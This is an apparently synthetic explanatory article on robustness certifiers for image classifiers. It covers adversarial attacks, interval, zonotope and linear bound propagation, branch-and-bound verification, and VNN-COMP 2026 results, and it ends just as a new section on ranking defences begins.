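# Robustness certifiers as tests of defences and as training objectives

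## What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certifier is a program that proves, for a given classifier and input, that no change to the input within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer. Researchers also call it a verifier, and they call the proof a certificate. They developed certifiers because a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers now use certifiers mainly to compare finished networks' defences against such changes without relying on any particular attack, and to train networks that are easier to prove robust.

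### Classifiers, margins and threat models

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −0.3 for truck, the margin is 1.5. The answer is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

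An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit is set by the threat model, which is the set of changes that a defence must withstand. This is usually all changes of size at most ε, the radius, in a chosen norm (a measure of length). In the L∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value, so every pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. In the L2 norm, the size is ordinary Euclidean length, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Work on training networks for certification mostly uses L∞.

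Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Radii for colour images are therefore small multiples of that step. A radius of 2/255 lets each pixel value move by up to two steps. A radius can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, objected to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, because an attacker who can move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

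Five combinations of dataset and radius recur in the literature, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) benchmarks certified-training methods on them. Researchers compare most of these methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. The table gives its clean accuracy (the share of unchanged test inputs it classifies correctly) after ordinary training.

| Dataset | Images | Usual L∞ radii | Clean accuracy, ordinary training |
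|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale, 28×28 pixels, 10 classes | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | varied objects, colour, 64×64 pixels, 200 classes | 1/255 | 47.96% |

MNIST tolerates much larger radii because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after changes of 0.25.

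### Attacks and adversarial training

An attack searches the allowed set for a change that makes the classifier err. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image or at a random point near it and computes how the loss, the training measure of error, responds to each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Many repetitions follow. In symbols, with Π for the pulling back and y for the correct label:

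x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues used the same attack for training. They wrote the task of finding a robust network with weights θ as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss at the worst allowed change δ. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to make that loss small, which is the outer minimisation. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. Training therefore lowers the loss at the worst point PGD finds, but the true worst-case loss may be higher.

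Measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at radius 0.3 classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 95.6% under an attack of a single gradient step, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20.

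*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make such figures comparable. Two are versions of PGD with an automatic step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the network's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The variety matters because plain PGD can stall when a network is extremely confident, since the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, the PGD variant with cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while the variant with the other loss reduced it to zero. AutoAttack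 found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

Two years before AutoAttack, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a usable gradient but leave the adversarial examples in place. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the threat models their developers had chosen.

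Thermometer encoding, a typical case, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. The encoding jumps from level to level, so it has no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward as designed but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers' strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised over the whole distribution of random choices and reduced accuracy to zero. The two defences whose claimed robustness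 they could not reduce were both forms of adversarial training.

Breaking a defence takes one successful attack, as the same paper observes, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A certificate can show this because it covers every change the threat model allows, including those that a future attack might find. Testing against a list of attacks cannot, however long the list.

### Certificates and certifiers

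A certificate for an input x at radius ε is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every x′ within ε of x. When the answer on x is correct, this amounts to a statement about the smallest margin anywhere in the allowed region:

min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of margin(x′) > 0

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so no known method is fast in every case. Many certifiers therefore compute only a lower bound on the smallest margin. If that bound is positive, the smallest margin is also positive, which proves that the network is robust at that input.

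For a linear classifier the exact answer takes one line. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier answers with the sign of w·x + b. The margin, up to a constant factor, is m = y(w·x + b). A change δ alters it by y(w·δ). If no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, the most harmful choice moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and the margin drops by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or ε‖w‖₁. The classifier is therefore robust at x exactly when m > ε‖w‖₁, and the certified radius is

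ε* = m / ‖w‖₁

No smaller change can alter the predicted class, but a change of exactly this size can reach the boundary between the classes. For the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a radius of m / ‖w‖₂. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives both this result and the L∞ one. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between the correct class's weights and those of each other class, and the smallest resulting radius is the one certified.

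A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.2 gives the three-pixel input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), whose correct label is +1, a score of 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9. Since ‖w‖₁ is 3.5, the certified L∞ radius is 0.9 / 3.5, or about 0.257. At ε = 0.2 the worst input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), whose score of 0.2 is still positive. At ε = 0.3 the worst input is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which is an adversarial example because its score is −0.15. The L2 radius is 0.9 / 2.29, or about 0.393, but this larger number does not mean a stronger guarantee, because the two radii describe regions of different shape.

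With three pixels, even a large change doesn't eliminate the margin. Real images have many more pixels, and each one with a nonzero weight increases ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images after the worst change at radius 0.25.

### Three accuracies

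On a set of test inputs, certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the radius. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacks tried. They always stand in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

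Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, because a sound certifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example, though it may fail to certify some robust inputs. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because every successful attack reveals an input that is not robust, but the attacks may miss others. The comparison requires the same network, test inputs and threat model for both measurements.

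Certified accuracy is sometimes close to accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose developers had trained it for certification at radius 0.3 and had reported 96.38% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. The certified accuracy was 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, and no future attack can lower the measured figure by more than 0.64 percentage points. The gap can also be much larger. Mao and colleagues trained a CNN7 network on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training with PGD at 2/255. Its accuracy under attack was 72.41%, but a leading certifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images. A CNN7 they trained for certification at the same radius had 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% accuracy under attack.

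A failed attack therefore does not prove that a network is robust. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the adversarial examples found by a strong iterative attack with the nearest ones that exist. They used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for a complete certifier called Reluplex, and narrowed down the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. Where the search finished, that example was on average about 12% closer in L∞ than the one the attack found, and in many instances it was 30% or 40% closer. At any radius between the two distances, the attack fails although an adversarial example exists. The attack missed the closer examples because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

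A failed certification proves just as little, because it can mean either that the input is not robust or that the certifier is too loose to certify it (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). A complete certifier settles the question with a counterexample if it finishes, but on a large network it often runs out of time. Soundness does not make a failure more informative, since a program that certified nothing would also be sound. The ten uncertified CIFAR-10 images are therefore not evidence that adversarial training failed, though the 72.41% does not prove that it worked either.

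### What a certificate leaves open

Robustness and certifiability are logically independent, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, though people often treat them as the same property. A network may be very hard to fool even though no available method can prove it. A linear classifier is always certifiable, because one division gives its exact radius, but it is not robust if its margins are small. The classifier of threes and sevens is an example, and the formula that certifies it also shows how badly it fails.

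A certificate shows that a network's answer stays the same throughout the allowed region, not that the answer is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog may output "dog" for every input in that region. Checking correctness requires the true label, which is available for test data but not in deployment. Certified accuracy counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified on all of them but score only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

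Finally, each certificate covers only the area around one input. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two answers. In the three-pixel example, any point with 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 0.2 has a certified radius of zero. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects to certification on the grounds that proofs at selected points do not add up to robustness at all points. This is correct, and it means a certified test score cannot show that a classifier is safe on every input, but the individual proofs remain valid. Researchers who want a global guarantee therefore have to use a weaker one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra output that marks inputs too close to a boundary to certify, and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only where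 the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

Most certifiers check robustness around one input at a time, and certified accuracy summarises the results on one test set. It doesn't predict how often new inputs will be certifiable unless they come from the same source as the test inputs. A user who needs a guarantee for a particular new input has to run the certifier on it. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) points out that the user also needs a fallback for when the certifier returns no certificate.

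## How certifiers compute bounds for a trained network

A certifier cannot run the network on every input in the allowed region. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that even if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to test. Certifiers instead start with a set that contains the whole region and, for each layer in turn, compute a simple shape, such as a box, that contains everything the layer can output. The last shape gives a lower bound on the margin, and a positive bound is a certificate. The shapes may also contain values that the network never produces. These extra values can lower the bound enough that the certifier misses a valid proof, but they cannot lead it to issue a false certificate.

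Most networks in this literature alternate affine steps and ReLU steps. An affine step multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants (a convolution is a special case). A ReLU step replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a ReLU receives an input z that lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. In both cases it acts as a linear function, which is easy to handle exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be off or on within the region, and its graph bends at zero. Certifiers replace this bent graph with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains it. A relaxation is tighter when the resulting bounds are closer to the true range.

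Two networks, each with a single input x between −1 and 1, are small enough to check by hand. In both, y is the margin.

Network A: y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Network B: y = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − x/2

Network A computes 1.5 − |x|, so its smallest margin is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1. Network B computes 0.25 + |x|/2, so its smallest margin is 0.25, at x = 0. Both are robust on the whole region, and a certifier succeeds if its lower bound on the margin is above zero.

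### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a lowest and a highest value for every neuron. To find the lowest value after an affine step, it takes the lower end of each input that has a positive weight and the upper end of each input that has a negative weight. With W⁺ for the positive weights, W⁻ for the negative ones and b for the constants, the new bounds are

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

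A ReLU step turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole procedure takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

For a single affine layer the intervals are exact, and they reproduce the drop of ε‖w‖₁ in the margin of a linear classifier. Over several layers they can become loose, because IBP treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same input. In Network A, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so IBP computes a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The margin could be that low only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. In Network B the bound is 0.25 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.25, which would require x to be 1 while ReLU(x) is 0. Both bounds are negative, so IBP fails to certify either network.

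### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons. It describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

neuron = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …

Two neurons that share a symbol move together. An affine step only adds and rescales the coefficients, so it introduces no error.

In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues brought this technique to neural networks from program analysis, where it is part of a framework called abstract interpretation. They illustrate it with four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope contains seven, and a polyhedron (a region bounded by arbitrary linear inequalities) contains five. The minimum of 2x₁ − x₂ over the four points is −1. The box gives a lower bound of −3,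 the zonotope −2 and the polyhedron −1. Polyhedra are the most precise of the three, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially, which makes them impractical for networks with thousands of neurons.

The AI2 certifier handled an unstable ReLU by cutting the zonotope in two at zero, setting the negative part to zero, and enclosing both parts in a new zonotope. This was slow and often loose. In the certifier DeepZ, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the cutting and joining with a formula:

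ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ·e, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

Here e is a new noise symbol. The formula encloses the bent graph in a parallelogram between the lines λz and λz − λl, and the paper proves that no other slope λ gives a smaller area.

In the toy networks l is −1 and u is 1, so λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4. For Network A,

ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4

The terms in x cancel in the sum, so the sum lies between 0 and 1 and the lower bound on y is 0.5. They also cancel for Network B, leaving y = 0.5 + e₁/4, which is at least 0.25. Both bounds are exact, but only because a slope of 1/2 happens to work well for both networks. For a network that outputs ReLU(x), the formula gives a lower bound of −0.5, while intervals give the correct minimum of 0.

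On the largest network in its experiments, which had 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ certified 97% of the MNIST images tested at radius 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, the certified share fell from 97% at radius 0.1 to 37% at radius 0.3, and the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol. The certified share could have fallen because of looser bounds or real adversarial examples, and the experiment does not separate the two. Both networks were also trained in a way meant to make certification easier.

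### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The certifiers CROWN and DeepPoly enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines that need not be parallel:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin. It is valid for every α in that range because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. CROWN and DeepPoly use only α = 0 and α = 1. They set α to 0 if u ≤ −l and to 1 otherwise, which gives the smaller area between the lines.

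The certifier bounds the margin by back-substitution. It first writes the margin as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer. For a lower bound, it then replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This gives an expression in the neurons of the previous layer. The certifier repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain, and only then inserts their lowest and highest values. Terms that depend on the same neuron can therefore cancel, whereas IBP loses these dependences at each layer.

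In Network A both ReLUs have negative coefficients, so the upper lines apply. They are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). Substituting them gives

y ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5

which is the true minimum.

Singh and colleagues work through a larger example for DeepPoly. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, feed two ReLUs, x₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a neuron in the next layer adds their outputs. Each ReLU outputs at most 2, so interval bounds limit the sum to 4. DeepPoly's upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, back-substitution limits the sum to 3.

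At the end of the same example, one logit lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, which doesn't prove that the first logit is always larger. When the certifier applies back-substitution to the difference of the two logits, a neuron that feeds both cancels out and the lower bound rises to 1. Certifiers therefore bound the margin directly instead of comparing separate bounds on the logits.

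Both 0 and z are valid lower bounds on ReLU(z), but DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron. If it kept both, substituting them into an expression containing p such neurons with positive coefficients would produce 2^p expressions. Even with one line each, back-substitution takes far more computation than IBP. The certifier has to repeat it for the neurons in every hidden layer, because the lines for the next ReLUs depend on l and u. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons each, bounding one neuron takes a number of operations proportional to n²L. The calculations for different neurons in a layer are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

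Network B shows what the restriction to α = 0 or 1 can cost. Its ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the lower line applies:

y ≥ 0.25 + αx − x/2 = 0.25 + (α − 1/2)x

This falls to −0.25 at x = 1 when α = 0, and at x = −1 when α = 1. Neither choice certifies the network, though the zonotope did, so neither relaxation is tighter in every case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared both with IBP on an MNIST network after ordinary training. For each method, it plotted the share of images certified against the radius and measured the area under the curve. IBP scored 0.73, the DeepZ relaxation 3.00 and CROWN 3.36. These figures come from one network, but the same ordering is common in the literature.

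### Optimised linear bounds

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a certifier can search for a good one. The method α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, with a separate slope for each unstable neuron. In Network B, the lower bound as a function of the slope is

0.25 − |α − 1/2|

The search might start at α = 0, where the lowest point of the line is at x = 1. Raising α lifts the line there, so the gradient is positive and the search increases α. At α = 1/2, the term in x disappears and the bound reaches 0.25, the true minimum.

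In a deep network, the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges l and u of later neurons. α,β-CROWN, a certifier that includes α-CROWN, therefore optimises the bounds on hidden layers together with the final bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Like a PGD attack, the search can get stuck before it reaches the best solution. The bound is then lower than it could be but still valid, so the certifier can stop the search at any step.

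### The convex relaxation barrier

All the relaxations so far enclose each ReLU separately in a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The smallest convex set around an unstable ReLU's graph is a triangle, which three inequalities describe:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A certifier can impose all three constraints on every neuron by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The solver handles the constraints together, without writing out the 2^p combinations. For given ranges l and u, no method that encloses each neuron in its own convex set can give a better bound than this program, because every such set contains the triangle. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Linear bounds can reach it with better slopes but cannot exceed it.

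The sum x₅ + x₆ from the DeepPoly example illustrates the barrier. Its true maximum is 2. If both ReLUs are on, the sum is 2x₁, and if only one is on, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, none of which exceeds 2. The linear program returns 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both ReLUs receive the input 1, and their triangles allow each of them to output 1.5. Neither tighter ranges nor a different α would help, since the ranges from −2 to 2 are already exact and only the upper lines affect this maximum. If a network had the margin 2.5 − x₅ − x₆, the true minimum would be 0.5, but the program would give −0.5, and no single-neuron relaxation could certify the network.

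The relaxation is loose because it allows both ReLUs to reach the top of their triangles at once. A multi-neuron constraint rules this out by limiting them jointly:

x₅ + x₆ ≤ x₁ + 1

The inequality holds in all four combinations of on and off. With both off, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. With one on, the left side is x₁ plus or minus x₂, which is at most x₁ + 1 because neither x₂ nor −x₂ exceeds 1. With both on, it is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ is at most 1. Since x₁ + 1 is at most 2, adding this constraint bounds the sum by 2, its exact maximum, and raises the margin bound to 0.5.

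The number of possible groups of neurons grows quickly with the size of the network. Jovanović and colleagues did not use multi-neuron relaxations because they required too much computation for training. Cutting-plane methods limit the computation by adding only constraints that are likely to help. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real output of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. The constraint above is a cutting plane because it excludes the impossible point where x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and both ReLUs output 1.5. In α,β-CROWN, the GCP-CROWN component adds cutting planes to the linear bounds, and the BICCOS component derives new ones during the search that the certifier runs when a single bound is not enough.

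### Complete methods

Complete methods overcome the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. If a certifier fixes every unstable ReLU as on or off, the network becomes affine on the part of the region where that pattern holds, and a linear program finds the exact minimum there. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k patterns, so a practical method must avoid examining most of them.

Reluplex, the complete certifier that Carlini and colleagues used to measure distances to adversarial examples, builds on the simplex method for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and at first ignores the connection between them. After finding values that satisfy the linear constraints, it looks for a ReLU whose output does not match its input and repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the same ReLU keeps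 needing repair, which means many ReLUs never need a split. Gehr and colleagues still found that, on fully connected networks with 1,200 or more neurons, Reluplex took hours to verify properties that AI2 verified within minutes.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) hands the search to a general-purpose solver. It gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and describes the output v by

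v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These inequalities force v to equal z if a is 1 and to be 0 if a is 0, so together they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, and eliminating a from the inequalities then gives back the triangle. MIP therefore gets past the barrier by searching over whole values of a. Tight ranges matter because a wide gap between l and u makes the starting triangle large. α,β-CROWN uses MIP on smaller networks, with ranges that α-CROWN has already tightened.

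The most successful tools use branch and bound, which works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, search for an adversarial example with an attack. If the attack finds one, the input is not robust.
3. If neither step settles the question, split the region into two parts and treat each part in the same way.

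The network is robust when every remaining part has a positive lower bound. On Network A, splitting at x = 0 is enough for even interval bounds to prove this. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. The other half follows by symmetry.

Tighter bounds are still worth the extra computation because they can reduce the number of splits, as network B shows. After a split at 0, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.25 on the negative half but still −0.25 on the positive half. It needs two more splits, at 0.5 and 0.25, to make the bounds on all four parts positive, and the lowest is then 0.125. Linear bounds need only the split at 0, because the ReLU is then stable on each side and back-substitution gives 0.25 on both.

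A certifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but an image has hundreds or thousands, and halving the range of one pixel changes little. On larger ReLU networks, certifiers usually split on whether a particular neuron is on or off. The certifier PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones.

A split on a neuron in a deep layer creates a complication, because the condition z ≥ 0 does not translate into simple limits on the pixels. Solving a linear program for each part would take the condition into account, but slowly. β-CROWN, the other half of α,β-CROWN's name, adds it to the linear bounds with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz can only lower the margin, so

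y ≥ y − βz

and any lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on y. In Network B, the case x ≥ 0 gives y = 0.25 + x/2. If the certifier kept the original limits on x and ignored the condition, its bound would be −0.25, at x = −1. With β = 1/2 the right-hand side becomes 0.25 for every x, which is the correct minimum. The certifier tunes β by gradient ascent in the same way as α, and a graphics processor can handle many parts of the region at once.

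For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem belongs to NP because, for the right pattern of on and off neurons, a linear program can confirm the counterexample quickly. To prove that it is as hard as any problem in NP, one can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. Take one input between 0 and 1 for every variable. For the clause "p or not q or r", add the neuron

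ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r)

When all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. An output equal to 1 minus the sum of these neurons is therefore 1 exactly when every clause holds. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, a second output sums ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all variables p. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0.

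A certifier that settled every such question in polynomial time could therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do. NP-completeness does not prove that verification must take exponential time, and it is little guide to how hard a typical network is to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas were satisfiable, and four of the 13 tools solved them all.

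### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared certifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks, from image classification to aircraft control. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gained nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Finishing early gained no extra points. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 tasks the same weight as one with 1,080.

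| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Tasks solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the tasks. It had also won the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was a newcomer. Its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, combining most of the techniques described above, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, MIP and branch and bound.

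Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much the search contributes. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because SuperSimple had results on only 17 benchmarks, and the designers of several benchmarks had removed images that plain CROWN could certify. On one such benchmark, with CIFAR-100 images, SuperSimple proved nothing and α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

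Complete methods have become much faster on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In early work, checking one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, and many tasks took only a few seconds.

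The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and five image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
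| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every task on VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but some of those tasks allow a change to only one pixel, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes. The vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to certify, and the radius was only 1/255. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 tasks unsolved after 100 seconds each. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose than a ReLU, such as the softmax and products of two neurons. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks, but the benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples, so it could hardly reveal a wrong proof.

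The traffic-sign networks round most weights and neuron values to +1 or −1, which replaces the bend of a ReLU with a jump. α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 tasks on these networks, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved robustness on any of the 45. The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network depends more on its number of unstable neurons than on its number of parameters. A program called Relusplitter generates harder tasks by rewriting a network so that more of its neurons are unstable, without changing the function it computes.

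The shares of benchmark tasks solved do not carry over to image classifiers in general. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out the easiest images, which lowers the score, but its networks were trained using CROWN, which makes proofs easier. Networks trained for certification can still be hard to verify. On a new benchmark of such networks, selected to include hard cases, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 tasks.

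## Judging competing defences with one certifier

Developers usually test a new defence with attacks, so its score depends on which attacks they try. A certifier seems to be a neutral test because its proofs hold against every attack within the threat model, known or not, and it applies the same calculation to every network. If these properties make the test fair, a network with higher certified accuracy is more robust, and one certifier can rank all competing defences.

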